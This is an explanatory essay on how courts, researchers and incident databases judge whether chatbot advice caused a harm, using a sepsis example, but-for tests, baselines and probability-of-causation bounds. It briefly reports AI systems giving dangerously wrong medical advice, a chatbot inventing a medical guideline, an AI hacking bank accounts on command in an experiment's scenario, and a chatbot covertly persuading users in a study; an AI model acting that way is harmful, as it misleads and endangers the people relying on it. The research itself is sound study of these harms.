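# Deciding whether AI advice caused a reported harm

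## What does it mean to say that AI advice caused a harm?

People ask AI systems for advice about symptoms, debts, legal disputes and personal crises, and some of them later come to harm. It is often hard to tell whether the advice caused the harm, because people tend to ask when something is already going wrong and might have gone wrong regardless. Doctors face the same problem when a patient dies after a mistake, and tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, has long required an injured person to show that the defendant's conduct made a difference. The problem now arises in lawsuits over chatbots. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) begins with the deaths by suicide of two American teenagers, in 2024 and 2025, who had grown emotionally dependent on chatbots. Both families blame the chatbots and sued the companies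 behind them, and they need to prove causation to win.

### Two links

Suppose a man in his forties has had a fever since the afternoon. By eleven at night he is shivering, breathing fast and struggling to follow the film he is watching. He types his symptoms into a chatbot and asks whether he needs to go to hospital. The chatbot replies that it sounds like flu and can wait until morning, so he goes to bed. His sister finds him barely conscious at nine the next morning, and he dies the day after of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis sometimes kills people even when they get prompt and correct care.

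Saying that the advice caused his death involves two claims. The first is that he stayed at home because of what the chatbot told him. This is the behavioural link, which connects the advice to what the person did. The second is that he died because he stayed at home. This is the outcome link, which connects what the person did to the harm. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

Suppose a text message from ten o'clock shows that he had already decided to sleep it off and would have gone to bed whatever the chatbot replied. Then the chatbot did not cause the delay, even though the delay may well have killed him. Courts see the same pattern in cases about product warnings. A man who hurts himself by misusing a product, and sues because it carried no warning, will probably lose if he admits he would never have read one, as Robertson notes in *Causation in the Restatement (Third)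 of Torts* (2009).

Suppose he would have taken a taxi to hospital if the chatbot had told him to, but by eleven the infection could no longer be treated. Then the outcome link fails. An English judge decided a similar case in the late 1960s. A night-watchman came to a hospital after hours of vomiting. The casualty doctor, without seeing him, sent word by telephone that he should go home and call his own doctor. The watchman died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later. The judge found that the hospital had breached its duty but was not liable, because even if the staff had admitted him, they would have had little or no chance of giving the antidote in time.

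The links also call for different evidence. In a case like this, the outcome link is mostly a medical question, while the behavioural link depends on what the person was thinking. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, applies a strict rule to the behavioural link, marking it as causal only where there is explicit evidence that the user acted because of something the AI said or did. "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" counts, but a remark about a terrible decision last week that doesn't mention the AI does not. The rule guards well against over-counting, but it depends on the user coming back to report what happened. The man with the fever never wrote again, so his death would be recorded as "unknown" or "no".

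### The but-for test

The usual way to test both links together is to ask whether the harm would have happened without the thing blamed for it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* phrases it as "but for the defendant's action, would the victim have been harmed as she was?" If the answer is no, the action was a cause in fact. For the man with the fever, we have to ask whether he would have acted differently with different advice, and whether he would then have lived. The advice counts as a cause under this test only if both answers are yes.

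This is a test of necessity, and any harm has many necessary conditions. He would have lived without the infection, and he might have lived if his sister had visited that evening. Calling the chatbot a cause therefore does not rule out other causes or rank it against them. Robertson defends the test as close to ordinary speech. Someone who drops a shoe and asks "Did I wake you?" wants to know whether you would have stayed asleep if the shoe had not dropped. Courts relax the test in some situations, such as when either of two causes would have done the damage alone. They also require proximate cause, which cuts off responsibility for remote or freakish consequences.

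### Compared with what?

Judging whether AI advice caused a harm requires a baseline, which is the alternative that replaces the actual advice in the comparison. For AI advice, there are at least four plausible baselines. For simplicity, suppose that treatment by two in the morning would certainly have saved the man, that treatment after breakfast would certainly have failed, and that nobody can say whether treatment between those times would have worked.

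| Baseline | What the man does instead | Did the advice cause his death? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | Follows his own inclination and goes to bed | No |
| A correct answer | Reads "go to hospital now" and takes a taxi | Yes |
| A refusal or referral | Rings the night line that the chatbot suggests; a nurse calls back at three and he reaches hospital at four | Nobody can tell |
| The source he would otherwise have used | Phones his sister, who drives him in; or finds a web page that lists flu first, and stays at home | Yes if the sister, no if the web page |

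"No AI at all" and "the source he would otherwise have used" are different baselines, though they can look the same. The first assumes that the man would have followed his own inclination without consulting anything else, whereas the second allows for him looking elsewhere. The second is perhaps more realistic for someone worried enough to describe his symptoms to a chatbot at eleven at night.

People can agree on all the facts and still give different answers to this question. In *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, Broadbent (2009) adapts an old example about a man with stomach ache. His wife blames the parsnips he had for dinner, and his doctor blames an ulcer. Both are right, because they are making different comparisons. His wife wants to know why he is in pain tonight and not on other nights, while the doctor wants to know why he is in pain when other men eat parsnips and feel fine.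 Broadbent proposes that courts treat the choice of comparison as a question of law, and then decide as a question of fact whether the defendant's act made the difference under that comparison.

For negligence the law has a standard contrast. Schaffer (2011), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argues that courts do not really imagine the defendant's act away. They put lawful conduct in its place and ask whether the plaintiff would have met a better fate. Robertson's version of the procedure has four steps:

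1. Identify the injury.
2. Identify the negligent conduct.
3. Imagine that conduct corrected just far enough to stop being negligent, with nothing else changed.
4. Ask whether the injury would then probably not have happened.

The third step matters a good deal for chatbots. It requires only a careful enough answer, not the best possible one, and just a referral to a night line might meet that standard.

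When a defendant could have been careful in several ways, the but-for test can give contradictory results, a problem that Gilboa (2019), in *Multiple Reasonable Behaviors Cases*, calls causal underdetermination. Gilboa argues that courts mistake this for a lack of causation and so excuse negligent defendants who probably did cause the injury. This mistake also lets a defendant avoid liability by picking, after the event, whichever careful alternative would have failed to prevent the injury. One remedy Gilboa offers is to average the probability of injury across the careful alternatives. Suppose there were two, equally likely, which would have left the probability of injury at 0.6 and 0.2. Taken separately, the first implies that the negligence was not a cause, and the second implies that it was. The average is 0.4, so careful conduct would more likely than not have prevented the injury.

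In law, Shavell's *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability* (2024) considers a baseline similar to "no AI", but for driving. If a driver was speeding, the ordinary rule asks whether the accident would have happened had the driver kept to the limit. Shavell proposes asking whether it would have happened had the driver not been driving, which usually makes causation easier for the victim to prove. With AI advice, this kind of baseline can make causation harder to prove. A collision would almost never have happened without the car, but without the chatbot the man would still have had sepsis and been inclined to go to bed, so a family suing over his death would do better under the ordinary rule.

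Outside the courts, the choice of baseline is often less explicit. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) has editors of that public archive of reported AI harms ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system's "action, output, omission, or delegated authority". Most of that list suggests a "no AI" baseline, but removing an omission, such as a failure to warn, means adding the warning, so the comparison becomes one with a better answer. Safety researchers can construct the better answer directly. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) took simulated mental-health conversations, replaced the chatbot's first concerning reply with a calmer one, and continued each conversation from there. The chatbot's next reply scored as less concerning. This is a clean comparison,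 but it measures only the chatbot's next message, so it does not test the behavioural link.

Even an accurate answer can lead to worse decisions than no answer. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives a small model in which a person decides whether to treat a condition that may be in any of three states. Without AI, it is worth paying for a diagnostic test first. With AI, the person receives a signal that identifies the severe state without error, and stops looking for more information whatever the signal shows. The value of the resulting decisions falls by about 17.6 per cent, but the person still comes out ahead overall once the savings on tests are counted. Whether the AI caused harm therefore depends on what counts as harm as well as on the baseline.

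Formal definitions of harm also depend on a baseline. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures the harm of a decision against a default decision. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds that the person must also end up below a default level of well-being, which varies with context. On that definition, if the default is that a tenant recovers none of a deposit, a chatbot that helps the tenant recover half has done no harm, even if a better one would have recovered all of it. Changing the baseline between comparisons can make rankings circular. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) gives an example from tuberculosis treatment in which, compared in pairs, the second treatment beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. A company that tests a new style of answer against a refusal in one review and against no AI in the next could get a similarly circular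 ranking. It therefore helps to name the baseline before arguing about the evidence.

### One case and many

Whether chatbot advice killed this man is a separate question from whether such advice can kill anyone. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for judges, distinguishes the two in terms that US courts widely use. General causation is whether a kind of thing can cause a kind of harm at all, such as whether telling people with a high fever and confusion to wait until morning can lead to deaths. Specific causation is whether it did so in the case at hand, which here means whether the advice killed this man. Such advice can cause deaths without having caused his, as would be true if his infection was already too advanced to treat. According to the guide, using group studies to decide an individual case goes beyond the limits of epidemiology, although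 courts have developed ways of doing it through probabilities.

Group studies are vulnerable to confounding, which is a link between advice and harm that arises because something else leads to both. People who ask a chatbot about chest pain tonight will die at a higher rate this month than people who don't, mainly because they have chest pain. Randomised trials largely avoid this problem by assigning advice at random, but researchers cannot knowingly give people harmful advice to measure its effect. Confounding can also affect a single case. Sepsis can cause confusion, so the illness that was killing the man may also have made him readier to accept a comforting answer.

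### Cause and fault

Whether the answer was bad is a separate question. If a chatbot tells a woman with the same symptoms to wait, and she ignores it and goes to hospital, the answer is just as dangerous but causes no harm. According to Atherton and McGregor's guide, a wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually a product error, not an incident.

Advice can also make the difference to an outcome without being careless. Suppose the man had mentioned only a sore throat and a slight temperature, and the chatbot had told him to rest and to get help at once if his breathing changed. A careful nurse might have said the same. If he then slept through the warning signs and died, an answer sending him straight to hospital might still have saved him. Compared with that answer, the advice made the difference, but there was no carelessness for a court to correct. In a mixed case, a chatbot might invent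 a medical guideline to support advice that was sound on the facts it had. Inventing the guideline is a fault, but the death did not depend on it, and courts sometimes, though not consistently, refuse liability for that reason.

People do not judge causes by the but-for test alone. In one experiment, Carro and Lagnado described a user who orders an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, which it does. Participants thought the loss would have been about equally unlikely without the user as without the AI, so by the but-for test the two should be about equal causes. On a scale from 0 to 100, however, participants rated the user 82 as a cause and the AI 62. The gap in blame was twice as large, with the user at 87 and the AI at 47. Carro and Lagnado attribute the pattern to the AI's lack of autonomy. Hacking on command is very different from giving medical advice, but the result is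 a reason to ask jurors, editors and reviewers whether the harm would have happened without the AI's advice, and only then to ask them separately what "caused" it.

How certain the answer must be depends on how it will be used. A court decides who pays, so a mistake could charge a company for a death that the infection would have caused anyway, or leave a family uncompensated for a death that the advice caused. The AI Incident Database records allegations without ruling on every one. Its editors can correct a doubtful entry later, but people looking for patterns can't find an event that was left out. A safety team has to protect future users, so it can reasonably act on a suspicion that no court would accept. But a chatbot that sends everyone with a mild fever to hospital fills waiting rooms, and its users may stop listening to it.

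## How likely is it that the advice made the difference in one case?

The comparison of baselines assumed that treatment by two in the morning would certainly have saved the man with the fever. Doctors can rarely be so certain about one patient, but they may know the death rates for similar patients. Suppose that 8 per cent of people with his symptoms die if they get prompt care and 20 per cent die if they wait until morning. The man waited and died. Those rates give some information about the chance that the advice killed him, but less than people tend to assume.

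### From death rates to a probability

The computer scientist Judea Pearl formally defined this chance in 1999 and called it the probability of necessity. It is the chance that a person who received the advice and came to harm would have escaped the harm under the baseline. In symbols, it is P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1), where X = 1 means that the man received the advice, Y = 1 means that he died, and Y₀ is his outcome under the baseline, with 0 for survival. Statisticians often call the same quantity the probability of causation, as Dawid (2014) does in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*.

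An example with 1,000 people like him illustrates the outcome link by itself. If all of them wait until morning, 200 die, compared with 80 if they all go straight to hospital. At most 80 of the 200 would therefore have died anyway, and prompt care would have saved at least 120. This means waiting was necessary for at least 60 per cent of the deaths.

The 60 per cent minimum is for waiting. The minimum for the advice is lower if some people would have waited without it. Suppose the baseline is "no AI", and half of the 1,000 people would have gone to bed anyway but are otherwise like the rest. Without the advice, 500 people wait and 100 of them die, while 500 go to hospital and 40 of them die, for a total of 140 deaths. With the advice, everyone waits and 200 die. The advice accounts for 60 extra deaths out of 200, so the minimum falls to 30 per cent. If the baseline were a correct answer that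 everyone obeyed, all 1,000 would go to hospital and the minimum would still be 60 per cent.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general result for cases without confounding. The probability of necessity lies between two bounds:

- **Lower bound:** (risk with the advice − risk without it) ÷ risk with the advice, or zero if that is negative.
- **Upper bound:** the smaller of 1 and (1 − risk without the advice) ÷ risk with the advice.

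"Without confounding" means that the people who got the advice would have died at the same rate as everyone else if they had not got it. Tian and Pearl prove that tightening these bounds requires more assumptions or more data.

The upper bound is often 1, which doesn't narrow the range. In the fever case, 860 of the 1,000 would survive without the advice, so all 200 of the dead could be among them. The upper bound can fall below 1 when the harm is common. If 80 per cent of tenants who follow a chatbot's advice lose their deposits, against 50 per cent of similar tenants without it, the probability of necessity for a tenant who followed the advice and lost the deposit is between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent.

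### When the advice never saves anyone

The lower bound of 30 per cent is the actual chance that the advice killed him only if the advice never saves anyone, an assumption called monotonicity. Waiting at home could save a few people, such as someone who would have had a fatal reaction to a hospital drug or crashed on the way there. For each person saved, the advice caused one more death than the death rates show, because they show only the net difference between the two groups.

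The table gives the two extremes for 1,000 people, using only the death rates of 20 and 14 per cent.

| What happens to them | If the advice never saves anyone | If the advice saves as many as the rates allow |
|---|---|---|
| Die with or without the advice | 140 | 0 |
| Die only with the advice | 60 | 200 |
| Die only without the advice | 0 | 140 |
| Live either way | 800 | 660 |
| Share of the 200 deaths caused by the advice | 30% | 100% |

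Both columns give 200 deaths with the advice and 140 without, so a larger study would not show which column is right. The probability of necessity could be anywhere from 30 to 100 per cent. Civil courts usually ask whether causation is more likely than not, and these two death rates are not enough to answer that.

The right-hand column is far-fetched for sepsis, but monotonicity is less safe for advice to put off an operation or stop taking a drug, since operations and drugs can kill people. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, call the assumption strong, perhaps too strong. Data can sometimes refute it, for instance by showing that fewer people die with the advice than without. No data can confirm it, because it concerns what would happen to the same person both with and without the advice, and we can observe only one of those outcomes.

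A safer way to narrow the range is to use what we know about how the advice causes harm. It can kill someone only by making them wait. If half of these people would have waited anyway, and they are otherwise like the rest, then the advice made no difference to about 100 of the 200 who died. So the advice caused at most half of the deaths, and the range narrows to between 30 and 50 per cent. On these figures, it is not more likely than not that the advice killed him, even if prompt care kills some people. Dawid and colleagues give the general formula for a cause that works entirely through one intermediate step. In their example, knowing about the step narrows the range from 60 to 100 per cent to 60 to 76 per cent.

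### The doubled-risk rule

The lower bound simplifies to 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, the risk with the advice divided by the risk without it. This bound is one half when the relative risk is 2, so if the advice more than doubles the risk and there is no confounding, the advice was more likely than not necessary for the harm. Waiting meets this threshold, with a relative risk of 20/8, or 2.5, but the advice does not, with a relative risk of 20/14, or about 1.4.

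American courts have used this rule for decades in cases about drugs, vaccines and other exposures. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a defence lawyer's list of rulings, includes a 1982 case about the swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The federal court in California held that a claimant meets the burden of proof on causation whenever vaccinated people have more than twice the risk of unvaccinated people.

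The best-known statement came in 1995, when a federal appeals court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (43 F.3d 1311). The families of children born with limb defects blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The court noted that such defects occur in about one birth in a thousand anyway. The families therefore had to show a rate above two in a thousand among mothers who took the drug, and none of their experts on population studies said it was that high. The court added that a relative risk below two "actually tends to disprove legal causation".

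A relative risk above two puts the probability of necessity above one half, but a relative risk below two puts it below one half only if monotonicity also holds. Tian and Pearl therefore describe the courts' practice as a conservative reading of "more probable than not". *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, also notes that when the relative risk is below two, group evidence alone does not show whether causation is more likely than not.

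Texas has gone furthest in requiring evidence of a doubled risk. Leonel Garza was 71 and had a twenty-year history of heart disease when he died of a heart attack, less than a month after he started taking the painkiller Vioxx. His family sued the manufacturer. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al*, Hecht wrote for the Texas Supreme Court that the family's evidence did not meet the requirements the court had set in an earlier Bendectin case. According to vLex's *Texas Supreme Court Imposes Strict Standards Governing Use Of Epidemiological Evidence* (2011), claimants who rely on population studies now need two independent ones even to prove general causation, and each must show a doubled risk among people who used the product in much the same way as the claimant. That is an odd use of the rule, since a drug that raises a risk by half plainly can cause the harm.

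Schachtman Law's list also includes appeals courts, in litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Hanford nuclear site, that overturned trial judges who had required a "doubling dose" of radiation.

Medical treatment cases are closer to the man with the fever. Schachtman Law cites a 2009 federal appeal holding that Texas law requires a doubled risk of the bad outcome, and a 2012 appeal in which another federal court rejected expert evidence about the benefits of a clot-dissolving drug for stroke. Under such a rule, the man's family would have a stronger case against a hospital that had turned him away than against the chatbot's maker. He would already have decided to seek care when the hospital turned him away, so the comparison would be 20 per cent against 8, which is more than double. For the chatbot's maker it is 20 against 14, which is less than double, because some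 people in his position would never have sought care. Some courts soften this result by compensating for a lost chance of survival.

### Deaths that come sooner

The rule assumes more than monotonicity. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins (1988) raise an objection that applies even if the exposure never saves anyone. They distinguish excess cases from etiologic cases. An excess case would not have occurred by a given date without the exposure. In an etiologic case, the exposure played some part, such as making the illness come sooner. Every excess case is etiologic, but a study that counts cases up to a cut-off date measures only the excess.

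Their example is a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within twenty years 24 of them develop leukaemia, whereas 18 would have done so without the radiation. Suppose the radiation caused mutations in six men and did not affect the others. Then it caused six of the 24 cases, or 25 per cent. Suppose instead that it brought leukaemia forward by five years in every man who was going to get it. Six men whose illness would have begun after the twenty-year cut-off now fall ill before it, so the total is again 24, but the radiation harmed all 24. The same counts are therefore compatible with the radiation having harmed 25 per cent of the men who fell ill or 100 per cent of them.

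*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an even smaller example, with two pairs of twins in which one twin from each pair is exposed. In the first pair, both twins die during the study, but the exposed twin dies earlier. In the second pair, both survive. One of the two exposed people dies and so does one of the two unexposed people, so the relative risk is 1 and the estimated share of deaths caused by the exposure is zero, even though the exposure hastened the only death in the exposed group.

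Whether this matters depends on what counts as the harm. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts treat an exposure as a cause if, without it, the outcome would have happened later or not at all. By that standard, the fever figures may be too low. Suppose the death rates cover the month after the fever, and that waiting never saves anyone. Then 40 of the 200 dead would have gone to hospital without the advice and still died within the month, but perhaps two weeks later. If we count all 40 as harmed by the advice, the share of deaths attributed to it rises from 30 to 50 per cent. It can't go higher, because the advice did not change what the other 100 did.

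Greenland (1999) argues in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* that experts commonly treat the excess share as if it were the probability of causation, and that this error has entered precedents and legislation. Broadbent took up the argument in *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* and concluded that proof of specific causation does not require a relative risk above two, except under restrictive biological assumptions.

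Defenders of the rule have several replies. Schachtman Law accepts that the objections could be right in theory but says the claimant must prove that they apply. If there is serious evidence that an exposure affects some people differently, researchers can study that subgroup, and the relative risk within it will matter as before. The article also lists scientists who have endorsed the doubling rule. The judges in the Bendectin case conceded that the rule would leave some people uncompensated for injuries the drug had caused, but pointed out that paying everyone the drug might have affected would mostly pay people it had not injured.

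The burden-of-proof reply is reasonable as procedure, because courts need a rule for who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. But it doesn't support the claim that a relative risk of 1.4 tends to disprove causation, which is a claim about the evidence. Subgroup studies help when the exposure affects a recognisable set of people, but not in the leukaemia example, where nobody can tell a hastened case from one that would have come at the same time anyway.

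Greenland and Robins accept that timing sometimes doesn't matter. For deaths during childbirth, they argue, public health is concerned with whether the patient dies before the delivery is over, so excess deaths are the right thing to count. Much harmful financial or legal advice is similar. A tenant who misses a filing deadline loses the claim, and the exact day this happens hardly matters.

### Why group data cannot settle a single case

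Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, distinguish two questions that sound alike. At eleven at night, the man wants to know whether to go to hospital. His question is about the effects of causes, because he wants to know what will happen if he goes or waits. The death rates answer it well, at 8 per cent if he goes and 20 per cent if he waits, so he should go. After his death, his sister wants to know whether waiting killed him, which is a question about the causes of effects. She knows that he waited and died, but not whether he died because he waited.

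To answer her, we would need to know how many of the people who die after waiting would also have died with prompt care. Nobody can observe that number. A randomised trial of a million people would estimate the 8 and the 20 almost exactly, but the range for waiting would still be 60 to 100 per cent. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) calls this "irreducible uncertainty", which remains even with the best possible data on the effects of causes.

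This also answers an argument for the doubling rule. Richard Doll, the epidemiologist who helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer, thought one could say only how much an exposure had raised an individual's risk. Schachtman Law's *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)* objects that doctors routinely use group results to predict disease in individual patients and to choose their treatment. Doctors do, but they are answering the man's question, and the two death rates are enough to choose a treatment. Answering his sister's question also requires knowing the overlap.

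Applying any of these figures to one person also assumes that the person resembles the people in the data, which can be false because people choose whether to seek advice. Tian and Pearl give the example of an invented lawsuit over a man who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it, so the lower bound on the probability of necessity is only 12.5 per cent. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose the drug, and 2 in 1,000 users die, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. Since non-users are half of the population, their deaths amount to 14 for every 1,000 patients, as many as would die if nobody took the drug. Everyone who would have died without the drug is therefore a non-user, so the drug caused all the deaths among users and the probability of necessity is 100 per cent. Tian and Pearl chose these numbers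 to make the point, but people who turn to a chatbot late at night may also differ from the volunteers in a trial.

### What facts about the person can add

Facts about the person help by narrowing the broad group to people more like them. The Bendectin judges gave an example in a footnote. Suppose studies find that smoking multiplies the risk of a birth defect by 1.5 and drinking multiplies it by 1.8. A mother who smokes but never drinks could compare smokers who don't drink with non-smokers who don't drink. Excluding drinkers removes the defects that drinking caused, and her relative risk might then exceed two.

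More detail can also lower the estimate. The man was struggling to follow his film, which may have been an early sign of confusion. Suppose that among people already confused at that stage, 45 per cent die with prompt care and 60 per cent die after waiting. Waiting then adds 15 percentage points to their risk of death, compared with 12 in the wider group, so telling them to wait is more dangerous. But the probability that waiting made the difference in any one death now ranges from 25 to 92 per cent, and the lower end was previously 60. More of these people would have died even with prompt care, so it is harder to attribute any one death to the delay.

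Such details can help even when nobody knows them about the person in question. In an example from Dawid and colleagues, 36 per cent of people recover from a headache with aspirin and 18 per cent without it. If Ann took aspirin and recovered, the chance that the aspirin was responsible is between 50 and 100 per cent. The data can then be split into two equally large groups. In one, aspirin raises recovery from 12 to 60 per cent, and in the other it lowers recovery from 24 to 12 per cent. If Ann belongs to the group that aspirin helps, the range is 80 to 100 per cent. If nobody knows which group she belongs to, the range is still 67 to 100 per cent, because the harm in one group hid part of the benefit in the other in the combined figures. *Causes of Effects* (2021), which builds on Pearl's work, obtains narrower bounds in a similar way by combining personal characteristics with a diagram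 of what affects what.

Investigators can sometimes find how often a harm occurred in the place where the person was harmed. *Medicolegal Causation Investigation of Bacterial Endocarditis Associated with an Oral Surgery Practice* describes a woman who developed a heart infection after dental surgery. Of the 3,756 patients who attended the practice in 2013, 14 (0.37 per cent) had caught the same infection. The investigators compared that risk with her risk from other causes, such as her age and possible valve disease. A company could try a similar comparison if it had records of how one faulty version of a chatbot answered thousands of similar questions and could find out what happened to the users.

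Even after all this work, the range may still include values above and below one half. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who must decide on the balance of probabilities when the best available analysis puts the probability between 0.4 and 0.8.

For AI advice, the most useful individual facts are often about the behavioural link. The estimate that half of such people would have waited anyway substitutes for knowing what this man would have done. If he had texted at ten o'clock that he would sleep it off, he belongs with the 500 who would have waited, and with "no AI" as the baseline, the probability that the advice killed him is zero, whatever the death rates. If he instead booked a taxi for five past eleven and cancelled it a minute after the chatbot replied, he almost certainly belongs with the other 500, and the range for the advice rises to nearly that for waiting itself, 60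 to 100 per cent.

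## What would the person have done without the AI's advice?

A text message sent at ten o'clock, or a taxi cancelled a minute after the chatbot replied, would come close to settling whether the advice changed what the man with the fever did. Most people leave no evidence that clear, so an investigator has to estimate what the person would probably have done, starting from experiments on how people respond to AI advice and adjusting for anything that sets this person apart. Courts have long made this kind of adjustment, mostly in cases about doctors, accountants and valuers.

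### Experiments with medical advice

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) describes the experiment closest to the man's situation. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what they would do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted a different large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

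When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and the right course of action less than 44.2 per cent of the time. The control group did about as well on the course of action and better on the conditions. Some participants left out important symptoms, and some overlooked a model's correct suggestion. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

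The control group matches one of the baselines for the man with the fever, the source he would otherwise have used. Against that baseline, the chatbots made no difference on average to how well people chose what to do. They may still have changed individual decisions, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Something like this happened in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, a randomised trial in which lay people judged how urgently a patient needed care. Their overall accuracy was 54.8 per cent before they used ChatGPT and 54.2 per cent afterwards. But the share of cases they recognised as safe to manage at home fell from 16.3 to 8.1 per cent. The share of emergencies they recognised rose from 68.2 to 90.9 per cent, although that rise was not statistically significant.

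Participants in both experiments judged invented patients, and people may behave differently when they are ill themselves. However, in a survey cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41 per cent of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. In a test it also cites, ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies.

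### When the advice is wrong on purpose

Researchers have to give people bad advice to measure how often they follow it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the student, on a question the student had felt unsure about.

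In that last conversation, 95 per cent of students switched to the assistant's answer if the assistant had always been right before, and 61 per cent switched even if it had always been wrong. Whether the answer was true made no detectable difference. When an assistant that had always been right argued for a false answer, 96 per cent switched.

Some of these students would have changed their minds anyway. Their average confidence in their first answer was only 21 per cent, and Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. If that is right, we can apply the lower bound on the probability of necessity to the behavioural link. For the assistant with the perfect record, the bound is (95 − 40) ÷ 95, so at least 58 per cent of those who switched did so because of the conversation. For the assistant that had always been wrong, the bound is 34 per cent. However,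 the 40 per cent comes from a formula, not from a control group of students who reconsidered alone.

In further experiments, Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers from students. The students then relied about as readily on an assistant that was always wrong as on one that was always right. People asking for advice about a fever or a lawsuit are usually in the same position, since they don't find out whether one answer was right before they act on the next.

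People who start with a correct view are more likely to keep it. In the self-triage trial, a symptom-checking app gave wrong advice in 29 cases that participants had already judged correctly, and they gave up the right answer in only eight. Jones and colleagues also found that students who were more confident at the start switched less often.

Whether someone trusted the chatbot is less informative. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes a test in which a chatbot gave deliberately bad advice about computer security, such as turning off the screen lock. Participants completed 16 of 30 tasks using the bad advice, and four people who rated their trust as very low completed the task anyway. A company therefore can't show that a user ignored its chatbot just by producing a message in which the user calls it useless.

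Following bad advice does not always lead to harm. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of an AI system that advised clinicians in sixteen Kenyan clinics. Harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8 per cent of consultations, and clinicians adopted them fully or partly in 59 per cent of those cases. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result, so in many cases the advice may have changed what the clinician did without harming the patient.

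Following advice does not show that the advice changed what someone did. Someone who reports following advice to exercise more may have been planning to exercise more already. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial with 2,302 participants, in which people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of them said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5 per cent of a control group who had only chatted about their hobbies. The difference between these figures does not measure how many people acted differently because of the advice, since the two groups received different advice. The trial also deliberately avoided people in crisis, who feature in many of the lawsuits.

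### How much depends on the form of the conversation

Studies of persuasion have control groups, and their estimates of AI's influence vary widely. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people to discuss British policy questions with an AI system or a human persuader. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with the AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, while elite competitive debaters moved them by about 8. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Its effect fell to just under 10 points, about the same as that of debaters who had been coached against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

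Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted opinion by 21 points.

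Asking for advice is closer to the open conversation, because the user raises the subject and wants an answer. The chatbot usually has no instruction to persuade, but this may not make it much less persuasive. In experiments on conspiracy beliefs, *Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI system told only to supply relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief about as much as one told to persuade. The effect was much weaker when the system had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

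Instructions seem to matter more when people have money at stake. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI system told to raise money for Save the Children increased donations by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize with a charity if they won. Some first discussed it with a chatbot instructed to advise them but not to seek donations. They rated its advice as more convincing than advice from another person, but average donations did not differ detectably between people who consulted the chatbot, a person or nobody.

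The time between the advice and the action also matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A man who goes to bed minutes after reading an answer is much more likely to be acting on it than someone who sells a house months after reading one.

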